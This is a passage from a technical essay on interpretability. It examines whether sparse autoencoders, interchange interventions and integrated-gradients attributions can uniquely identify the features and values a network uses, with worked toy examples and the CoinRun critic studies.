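for every $z$ with few nonzero entries. With a small $\delta$, this means that any few directions from the dictionary are nearly perpendicular to one another. To see why it makes codes unique, take two codes with $k$ active features each that rebuild the same point. Their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and $D$ maps it to zero. If the property holds for $2k$ entries with $\delta$ below 1, the difference must itself be zero.

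If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9 (an angle of 26 degrees), $\delta$ is at least 0.9. Codes can then differ greatly even when reconstruction errors are small. Checking the property directly is infeasible, since a dictionary of 4,096 directions contains more than $10^{96}$ different sets of 40.

The SAE also has to learn the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a uniqueness theorem for this case. The theorem assumes that $M$ features describe all activations exactly, with at most $K$ active at once, and that a condition like the lower half of the isometry property holds. It also assumes that every combination of $K$ features occurs, in freely varying proportions. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of $M$ features describes the activations exactly with at most $K$ active at once. Every exact dictionary, whatever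 its size, sometimes needs at least $K$ active features, and one with fewer than $M$ features sometimes needs at least $2K$.

That theorem assumes that such features exist and does not establish whether training finds them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the SAE's training objective recovers the true features in the extreme case where two or more are almost never active at once.

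### Different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the two SAEs' features one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the dictionary directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

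SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. For SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features of a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many unmatched features still had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

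The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features, and it rose with longer training. Older, penalty-based SAEs overlapped more than TopK ones.

Even shared features can give different readings of an agent's values. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. That is far closer than chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but a value head whose weight vector $w$ has length 1 can still give one direction a weight of 0.71 and the other a weight of 0.

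### Different sizes

The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues mention a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text in a larger SAE. When they compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, they found 657 features in the larger one that had no close match in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

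An SAE can also learn a combination of features as a single feature. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features and activate two for each picture, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, and activate only "blue square". The second code is sparser, so the sparsity rule favours it.

Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second SAE on the dictionary of a large one. The second SAE approximated each of the large SAE's 49,152 directions by combining about four from a set of 2,304 more basic ones. It split the "Einstein" feature into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. The more basic directions accounted for 55% of the variation in the original ones, so the breakdown is far from exact.

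The coloured shapes are consistent with the uniqueness theorem because they don't meet its conditions. Red and blue never occur together, and every blue square is the same point. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, a single "blue square" direction could no longer reconstruct the pictures exactly.

Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to find the most common true features first and to keep them as the dictionary grows. They tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match, again at the 0.7 threshold, in every larger SAE up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while the figure for principal component analysis never exceeded 15%. Some broad features, such as one for words starting with "a", disappeared in medium-sized SAEs but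 returned in the largest ones. They no longer disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest, so at least some splitting comes from too strict a limit on active features.

This is the best evidence so far that part of the dictionary doesn't depend on its size. However, Peng and colleagues also point out an ambiguity that affects values directly. If a feature such as "potatoes" is active only when "food" is active as well, we can write

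$$z_f d_f + z_p d_p = (z_f + z_p)\,d_f + z_p\,(d_p - d_f).$$

Both versions have a food feature and a potato feature, which are active on the same texts. Suppose a value head has weights 3 for food and 1 for potatoes. For a text with both activations at 1, the food and potato terms are 3 and 1 in the first version, but 6 and −2 in the second. Potatoes therefore count as good in the first version and bad in the second, although anyone who labelled the features by looking at the texts that activate them would give both versions the same labels.

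### Where the instability comes from

Unstable features could be noise, or they could be different ways of dividing up something stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones were active less often and mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

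The unstable directions differed from run to run but spanned roughly the same subspace. This suggests that each SAE learns a different basis for that shared subspace. If so, the sum of the unstable features' value terms should be more reproducible than any single term. But the subspace is large, taking up about 60% of the layer's dimensions by the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used, which leaves a lot of room for different bases.

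Training on more data makes SAE features more consistent, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at much smaller sample sizes, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that the features have converged. Their theorem on when the features converge has to assume that the best solution is unique. If there are several best solutions, more data can bring training closer to them but can't determine which one it finds.

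In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features in crowded parts of the dictionary reappeared more often than isolated ones in SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. They had expected the opposite, because near-parallel directions are easy to confuse. Ranking features by crowding alone placed a stable feature above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The matches were real, since matched features were active on the same tokens, while a feature and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary usually weren't.

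The classical theory gives a sufficient condition for unique codes, whereas Lim and colleagues measured whether directions recur, so their result doesn't refute the theory. Perhaps crowded regions contain distinctions so important for reconstruction that every run has to learn them.

Another of their results fits the theory well. The share of stable features was 64% with 64 active features, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. The layer has 512 dimensions, so two codes with 256 features each can involve as many directions as there are dimensions. A dictionary of 8,192 directions can't keep every set of 512 nearly perpendicular. (Training also went badly in that case, and most of the features were almost never active.)

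### The same dictionary with different codes

Most of these comparisons cover only the directions in the SAEs' dictionaries. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and still describe the same input with different features, so comparing directions isn't enough.

The core of their proof fits in a plane. Let the dictionary contain the coin axis $(1, 0)$, the wall axis $(0, 1)$ and two directions between them, $(2, 1)/\sqrt5$ and $(1, 2)/\sqrt5$. Up to two features may be active. One encoder can always use the first pair and another the second pair, and both reconstruct every point perfectly. For the coin critic, with weights 3 and 2, the terms are:

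| Picture | Coin and wall axes | The two directions between |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | 3 and 2 | 2.67 and 2.33 |
| Coin only | 3 and 0 | 5.33 and −2.33 |

The totals necessarily agree, but depending on the encoder, a picture of a coin has either one positive term or two large terms, one positive and one negative. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, and the one in the proof is contrived, because all its directions lie in very few dimensions.

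Nelson and colleagues' positive result replaces the restricted isometry property with a weaker, measurable condition. It requires only that, for any two inputs in the data, the features active for either one be nearly perpendicular to each other. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy this condition and reconstruct almost every input well, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, up to order and sign. The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

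The data must also be varied enough. In particular, no two features can always occur together, which again rules out the coin agent's training levels. Nelson and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean, found that a second assumption, about how much the activations vary, was too weak, and replaced it with a stronger one.

They then changed the TopK SAE in three steps. The first lets activations be negative, so that one direction can serve for both a concept and its opposite. The second adds a penalty on departures from the isometry condition, which gives the "identifiable SAE", or iSAE. The third replaces the simple encoder with one that refines its code in five rounds. To compare two runs, they divided the number of features active in both codes by the number active in at least one:

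| Activations | TopK | Negative activations allowed | With isometry penalty | With five-round encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, from random directions | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M (text) | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| DINOv2 (images) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

The full method works almost perfectly on the artificial data, but the gains on real activations are smaller and less regular. With 40 active features, a score of 0.40 means that two runs share roughly 23 of them, and 0.63 means about 31. For Pythia, allowing negative activations produced that whole improvement, and the isometry penalty reversed part of it. The five-round encoder reconstructed the activations best, but its runs agreed least with each other, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training.

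Researchers can also change the network to suit the SAE. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) found that SAE directions don't become perpendicular by themselves, so it penalised overlap between the directions and then retrained Gemma 2 2B with the SAE built in. The model's scores on a mathematics test didn't fall. But retraining produces a different critic, which is a problem for someone who wants to know what an existing one values.

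### Agreement between runs and truth

The iSAE scores measure statistical identifiability (agreement between runs), not structural identifiability (recovery of the true features). Nelson and colleagues call agreement a "bare minimum", because two runs with conflicting results can't both have found the network's true features. We can check agreement on real data, but we could check recovery only if we already knew the true features.

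Even if SAEs agree on a set of features, those features may not be the true ones. For example, every SAE trained on the coin agent's original levels might find the same "coin and wall" feature. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the stricter definition, under which an SAE is identifiable only if training recovers the true dictionary and codes. It advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate description.

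A sensible label also doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were close to those for trained models.

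But features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens and, unlike those from trained networks, didn't become more abstract in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the structure comes from the text itself and is preserved when the text passes through a random network. So a critic's SAE may have a clear "coin" feature because coins are a distinct part of the pictures, even if the critic learned nothing about them.

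### A thousand animals or fifty attributes

Even a unique sparse dictionary might not contain all the features a network uses. Interpretability researchers have debated a thought experiment in which a language model has a direction for each of a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space. Fifty other directions, for attributes such as furriness and size, span the same space. Some parts of the network use the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants, while others use the attribute directions, for instance to work out whether a furry animal might trigger someone's allergy.

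We can write the activations as a sum over animals or as a sum over attributes:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j.$$

But we can't add up all 1,050 features using the activations the network reads as coefficients, because each of the two sets already sums to $x$ and together they give $2x$. Halving every coefficient corrects the total, but then none of the coefficients matches the activation the network reads.

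Now attach a linear value head. To keep the numbers small, take two attributes and three animals, with the value $V = 4 \times \text{furriness} + 3 \times \text{size}$:

| Animal | Furriness | Size | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Rabbit | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Elephant | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

According to the attribute list, the agent values furriness at 4 and size at 3. According to the animal list, it values bears at 4.8 and rabbits at 1.4, and is indifferent to elephants. For a picture of a bear, the attribute list gives two terms of 2.4 and the animal list gives one term of 4.8. Using both lists would count the bear twice.

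In the full example, the animal list is twenty times as long as the attribute list, but it contains no additional preferences, because the fifty attribute weights determine all thousand animal weights. If only one animal appears at a time, a strict sparsity rule favours the animal features, because describing an animal takes only one of them but up to fifty attributes. This agrees with the uniqueness theorem, which allows a smaller dictionary only if it uses at least twice as many active features. But the theorem identifies the sparsest description, while the part of the network that deals with allergies still reads furriness, which is an attribute.

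Some researchers object that the attributes are the real units, because an elephant in this model is just a certain combination of them. The reply is that describing the model only in attributes would make the store of elephant facts seem to depend on fifty separate things, when it responds to one combination of them.

As with other changes of coordinates, the value head doesn't determine whether the attributes or the animals are the right features. It reads a single direction, a 4:3 mix of furriness and size, which doesn't match any one attribute or animal.

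## Can interventions show which coordinates a network uses?

So far we have compared descriptions of a network's activations without changing the activations. The natural next step is to change one coordinate at a time, run the rest of the network, and keep the coordinates whose changes have the effects we predicted.

### Swapping one variable between two inputs

Predicting an effect requires a hypothesis about what the network computes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. Four objects appear in two pairs, and the question is whether both pairs show the same relation. Two circles and two stars get a yes, since both pairs match. A circle and a square next to two stars get a no. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

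$$B_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad B_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad \text{answer} = [B_1 = B_2].$$

A bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues also built a small network for this task, with numbers in place of the objects. Its first layer has four ReLU neurons, whose inputs are $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_1$, $x_3 - x_4$ and $x_4 - x_3$. The first two both output zero exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so together they store $B_1$. The other two store $B_2$.

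An interchange intervention tests this claim. We run the network on a source input with $x_1 \neq x_2$ and record the values of the two neurons for $B_1$. Then we run it on a base input in which both pairs match, but overwrite those two neurons with the recorded values. In the algorithm, this changes $B_1$ from 1 to 0, so the answer should change from yes to no. The interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If the predictions hold for every allowed intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler causal model that correctly describes the effects of those interventions.

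In trained networks, a variable rarely has its own separate set of neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to $B_1$, some to $B_2$ and the rest to neither. They then make the swap in the new coordinates and use $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the result back into activations. In the usual method, distributed alignment search, gradient descent adjusts $\phi$ until the swaps give the predicted answers. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the pairs task, no groups of neurons matched $B_1$ and $B_2$, but rotating the layer's activations was enough to find them.

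### One swap with two results

Choosing an alignment map again means choosing coordinates, and that choice can change the result of an intervention. Suppose the coin critic, $V = 5 + 3z_1 + 2z_2$, is given a base picture that shows only the wall and a source picture that shows only the coin. If we swap in the coin coordinate $z_1$ from the source and keep the wall coordinate $z_2$ from the base, the critic receives the coordinates for both objects and outputs 10. If we instead use $a = z_1$ and $b = z_1 + z_2$, swapping in $a$ while keeping $b$ adds the coin but also changes $z_2$ from 1 to 0, which removes the wall, so the critic outputs 8.

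Both results match the predictions, which are 10 for the first swap, from $5 + 3z_1 + 2z_2$, and 8 for the second, from $5 + a + 2b$. The two descriptions give the coin different weights, but both have perfect interchange accuracy, as does every other linear description of a linear head.

### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much stronger result for alignment maps that can bend the coordinates freely. Any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

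- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with texts or digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a coordinate in a suitable layer, with at least one coordinate per layer left over.
- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

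The proof works because countably many inputs produce only countably many activation vectors, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. So $\phi$ can give every activation vector its own value on every coordinate. The coordinate assigned to $B_1$ then identifies the whole input, and we can look up what $B_1$ should be. The same goes for $B_2$.

An interchange intervention combines coordinates from different inputs. If no ordinary input has that combination, we can choose which activations $\phi^{-1}$ assigns to it, so we pick activations from which the rest of the network produces the algorithm's answer for that combination. There are uncountably many suitable activation vectors and only countably many combinations, so each combination can have its own vector.

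The theorem covers only interventions whose values come from actual inputs, possibly after earlier swaps, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn some, using invertible neural networks as alignment maps. On the pairs task, accuracy with these maps was nearly perfect in every layer of a trained network. Accuracy with rotations, which are less flexible, fell in the third layer, which might suggest that $B_1$ and $B_2$ are no longer there. But the more flexible maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

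They also studied Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy was near-perfect for randomly initialised models of every size, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Those models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last condition. The map had learned to do the task itself, by supplying whatever activations would produce the right name.

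On the pairs task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies $x_1$ and computes the answer from it and the other inputs, but accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. A flexible map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, so it probably failed because it was too small.

### Almost any list of values

For a critic, the theorem means that we can choose one term of the sum nearly at will. Let $s$ be 1 if the sky in the picture is cloudy and 0 if it is clear, and suppose that the critic's estimate doesn't depend on the sky. We can still write

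$$V = 5 + \underbrace{2s}_{B_1} + \underbrace{(3z_1 + 2z_2 - 2s)}_{B_2}.$$

This algorithm gives the right total for every picture, and its first term says that cloudy skies are worth 2. If we take $B_1$ from a cloudy picture and $B_2$ from a clear one with a coin, it predicts $5 + 2 + 3 = 10$. A free map can send this combination to activations for which the critic outputs 10. The same works for nearly any other property and any other number, because $B_2$ absorbs the difference. (The theorem is about networks that choose among separate outputs, so strictly we should round the estimates, and the critic must be able to produce every total that the swaps require.)

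### Would linear maps be enough?

The theorem doesn't hold if we allow only linear alignment maps, which most published work uses. Geiger and colleagues list many tasks on which linear maps work well, including arithmetic and factual recall. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, though a small recurrent network trained to repeat sequences does. That network stores a symbol's position in a vector's magnitude and the symbol's identity in the vector's direction.

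But a linear map can produce the cloudy-sky result too, if the layer contains $s$ alongside $z_1$ and $z_2$. Take the coordinates

$$y_1 = 2s, \qquad y_2 = 3z_1 + 2z_2 - 2s, \qquad y_3 = z_1.$$

A picture with a coin and a clear sky has $y = (0, 3, 1)$. Swapping in $y_1 = 2$ from a cloudy picture gives $(2, 3, 1)$, which in the original coordinates means a cloudy sky, a coin and a wall. The critic outputs 10, as predicted, but only because the swap added a wall along with the clouds.

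*Parasite Features* (2026) shows this kind of failure in experiments. Even linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a variable the network doesn't have. More flexible maps raise the risk, and in one task such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. In the sky example, we could detect the false variable by checking whether the swap also moves $z_2$, but we would have to treat $z_2$ as one of the real coordinates.

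### Simplicity, generalisation and use

Another reply is to ask how complex a map must be to reach high accuracy. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. Simpler maps matched it only as training advanced, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's own ability. This suggests that training makes the variable easier to read, which a single accuracy score wouldn't show. However, Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task.

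We can also require the map to work on new inputs. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, which is good evidence that they had memorised how to steer the model with particular names. Geiger and colleagues put most weight on this requirement. They accept that, under their definition, every suitable network implements every algorithm if the maps are unrestricted, but they deny that all of these implementations are explanatory. If a child solves the pairs task by comparing relations when the pictures are shapes and faces, we should expect the child to solve it with up and down arrows too. An alignment map that fits only the original pictures gives no reason to expect that.

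Generalisation doesn't rule out the cloudy-sky example, because the linear map there is exact for every picture, old or new. All the other linear descriptions of a linear head are exact for every picture too.

A more promising approach is to require more of a representation than a structural fit. Geiger and colleagues adopt three requirements from earlier philosophical work. An internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. The sky coordinate carries information, but changing only the sky in a picture never changes $V$, so there is no sign that the critic uses it to forecast reward. A coin coordinate could pass all three tests. It might be high by mistake for a yellow gem, and the critic would then overestimate the reward. But to call this a mistake, we have to prefer the simple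 hypothesis that the coordinate represents "coin" to the more accurate one that it represents "coin or yellow gem". Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that misrepresentation seems to depend on such a preference.

### Many explanations without any change of basis

Interventions may not single out one explanation even if we consider only a network's own neurons. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also used interchange interventions to test two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

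The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had fewer spare neurons for each gate.

Part of the problem is redundancy, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates with a small example. Suppose neurons $A$ and $B$ both copy the input $X$, and the output is 1 if either is on. Switching off either neuron leaves the output unchanged, so this test can't distinguish between "only $A$ matters", "only $B$ matters" and "both matter". Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help us choose between $A$ and $B$, because they are symmetric. If we instead force $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, the output becomes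 1. If only $B$ mattered, it would have stayed 0, so this rules out "only $B$ matters". Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out "only $A$ matters" in the same way.

If the list of candidate explanations stays fixed, more interventions can only shrink the set of exact ones. Allowing more alignment maps adds candidates, and if the maps are unrestricted, no number of interchange interventions is enough to show which coordinates the network uses.

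### Comparing the result with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper recommends a similar check for neural networks. Run the whole analysis on the trained network and on $B$ copies with random weights, count the copies that score at least as well, and call that number $k$. Then

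$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/21$, or about 0.048. In one test, linear probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing. But their performance did not differ significantly from that of probes on 100 random copies at any layer, presumably because the words themselves reveal much of the sentiment.

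The perfect scores on random Pythia models would fail this check, since training adds nothing to them. The paper also suggests comparisons with randomly rotated layers, like those in the tests of the neuron basis. But beating random networks doesn't make an explanation unique. Two descriptions of a trained critic, one with weights 3 and 2 and the other with weights 1 and 2, might both pass easily.

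### Interventions that need no choice of coordinates

The safest intervention is to change the picture, since the critic's estimates for whole pictures don't depend on the internal coordinates. We can also replace everything that one layer adds to the residual stream. For example, we can run the critic on a picture without a coin, but insert what the layer adds when the same picture has one. The change in $V$ measures the coin's effect through that layer, and it stays the same if we rotate the stream's coordinates. In a ReLU layer we can do the same with a single neuron that is sometimes off, because the architecture only allows neurons to be reordered and rescaled. Neither experiment shows what the layer or neuron represents, and a redundant copy elsewhere may hide its importance.

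Experiments with directions need more care. If we subtract the activations for an empty picture from those for a picture with only the coin, and add the difference to the activations for the wall-only picture, we get $V = 10$ in both $(z_1, z_2)$ and $(a, b)$. With a linear head, we learn nothing new from this, because the result always equals $7 + 8 - 5$. In an earlier layer, where the rest of the network is nonlinear, we can test whether adding the same difference has the same effect in different situations.

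Erasing a direction is different, because we have to decide what to leave in place. The usual method removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction and keeps the part at right angles to it. For the picture with both objects, erasing the coin direction in $(z_1, z_2)$ leaves the wall and gives 7. In $(a, b)$, different directions are at right angles, and the same procedure gives 5.5. Rotations preserve right angles, so they don't change the result, but a linear value head also allows changes of coordinates that don't preserve right angles.

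## What did the CoinRun agents' value functions respond to?

Two studies examined real value functions in CoinRun, the video game behind the coin-and-wall example. In 2020, a team of interpretability researchers attributed a critic's value estimate to features inside the network and found that coins contributed positively to it. A year later, another group trained its own agents and then moved the coins, and the agents ran past them. When this group tested the critic, a coin made no discernible difference to its estimate.

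### The game and the first network

In the full game, the agent has to get past buzzsaws, lava and moving enemies to reach the coin. A program generates each level, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. Only the coin gives a reward, and the discount factor is 0.999 per step, so the value function is roughly the probability of finishing the level, reduced a little for the time it takes.

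The 2020 team trained a convolutional network on about two billion steps of play. Such a network applies the same small detectors all over a picture. The network received one 64 × 64 pixel picture at a time and failed about one level in 200. The team focused on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, because recognisable features were much harder to find in the others. This layer has 32 channels, each with one activation for every position in the picture.

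### Dividing the estimate among hidden activations

Let $A(x)$ be the activations of that layer for the picture $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. $F$ contains several nonlinear layers, so an activation has no fixed weight. We could multiply each activation by the slope of $F$ at that point, but the slope may have been different at lower activations. Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, averages the slope along a path instead. The 2020 team used the straight line from zero to the actual activations $a = A(x)$:

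$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha.$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, these attributions add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, a property called completeness. A positive attribution counts as evidence that the agent will finish the level, and a negative one as evidence that it won't.

One attribution per channel and position is too much to read, so the team grouped the channels with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of non-negative numbers as a sum of a few recurring patterns. The team collected attributions from a few thousand pictures, separated their positive and negative parts, and looked for patterns across the channels. For one picture they used four patterns, which they labelled "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right" based on the pictures that activated each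 one most strongly.

The attributions helped explain some of the critic's mistakes. At one point, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. The attributions traced this rise to a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall. The network had apparently mistaken the shape for a coin.

### The same total, divided differently

The total $V(x) - F(0)$ doesn't depend on the basis, but its division does. Suppose the layer has only two activations and the rest of the network computes $F(a) = a_1 a_2$. For $a = (3, 1)$, the total is 3. Along the path, the slope with respect to $a_1$ is $\alpha$, which averages 0.5, and the slope with respect to $a_2$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5. The attributions are therefore

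$$3 \times 0.5 = 1.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 \times 1.5 = 1.5.$$

(Using the slopes at the end of the path would have given 3 and 3, which is twice the total.)

Now describe the same activations by $s = a_1 + a_2 = 4$ and $d = a_1 - a_2 = 2$. In these coordinates $F = (s^2 - d^2)/4$, and the attributions are

$$4 \times 1 = 4 \quad\text{and}\quad 2 \times (-0.5) = -1.$$

The contributions still add up to 3, but two equal positive contributions have become a large positive one and a small negative one.

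*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows that integrated gradients has implementation invariance, meaning that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. This applies to attributions for the network's inputs, but two networks can compute the same $V$ from every picture and still have different hidden activations, as is the case here.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain sets of axioms. One set includes affine scale invariance, which means that changing a coordinate's unit or zero point does not change the attributions. None of the axioms requires the attributions to stay the same when we mix coordinates to form new ones. Like the economists' theorem on additive utility, the result determines how to divide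 a total among a given list of items, but not which list to use. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) uses this freedom to apply integrated gradients to the same model in different coordinates, such as the frequencies in a signal instead of its values over time.

Choosing the coordinates doesn't fix the division either. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, including the starting point and the path. If we start from $(1, 1)$ instead of $(0, 0)$, the second activation in the example has an attribution of 0 because it doesn't change along the path. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) uses a straight line between two inputs instead of between two sets of activations. The activations may then rise at different rates, such as $a_1 = 3\alpha^2$ and $a_2 = \alpha$, which gives attributions of 2 and 1.

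### Channels and features

In the CoinRun network, the layer ends in ReLUs, which single out its channels as a basis, so the choice of coordinates was not arbitrary. NMF could have mixed the channels again, but the team found that each NMF direction was close to one-hot, with nearly all its weight on one channel.

This is decent evidence for reading the channels one by one, though NMF can't return a direction that adds one channel and subtracts another. Sparse autoencoders can, and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) applies them to an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle. All the interpretable features they found were already present in single channels. For features related to the agent's actions, the channels matched the correct answers better than the autoencoder's features did.

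A single channel can still respond to more than one thing. CoinRun drew the agent's speed in the top left corner of each picture as two grey squares. The coin feature also responded strongly when the square for horizontal speed was white, meaning the agent was running right at full speed. The attributions distinguish these two cases because they include a position on the screen, but a single total for the "coin" feature would combine them.

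### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

To test the features, the team edited the next layer's weights so that it ignored the part of the activations along one feature's direction. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
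| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

After the buzzsaw feature was removed, buzzsaws killed the agent about 34 times as often, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. This increase was only about 39% of the increase caused by making buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. Further edits raised that share to around 50% before they began to damage other abilities.

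This confirms that the label "buzzsaw" was largely right. It is less direct evidence about value, because the failures depend on the policy, which shares the layer with the critic. The team removed the features for buzzsaws and left-moving enemies but not the one for coins.

### More levels, clearer features

The features were only this clear because the network had trained on many different levels. The team trained two networks for each of several numbers of levels, and two researchers judged how many of the features made sense. The table gives averages:

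| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The team's explanation, the diversity hypothesis, is that a network learns interpretable features if its training data are varied enough at the relevant level of detail. A network trained on only 100 levels can memorise them, and the critic from that setting seemed to use irrelevant background objects to count the steps to the end of a level. The team called the hypothesis "highly unproven" because the judgements of interpretability were subjective and the researchers could partly guess how many levels each network had been trained on.

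But even in 100,000 levels, the coin was always next to a wall. More levels of this kind can help a network detect coins reliably without training it to value them separately from walls.

### One per cent each, or three minus one

The 2020 team saw this problem in their own results, where some attributions had unexpected signs. In one picture, the buzzsaw channel had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. Their best guess was that this came from collinearity, which means that quantities vary together. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the long wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall.

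This may look like another case in which a change of basis redistributes the weights, but it isn't. Let $c$ be 1 when a coin is in view and $w$ be 1 when a long wall is:

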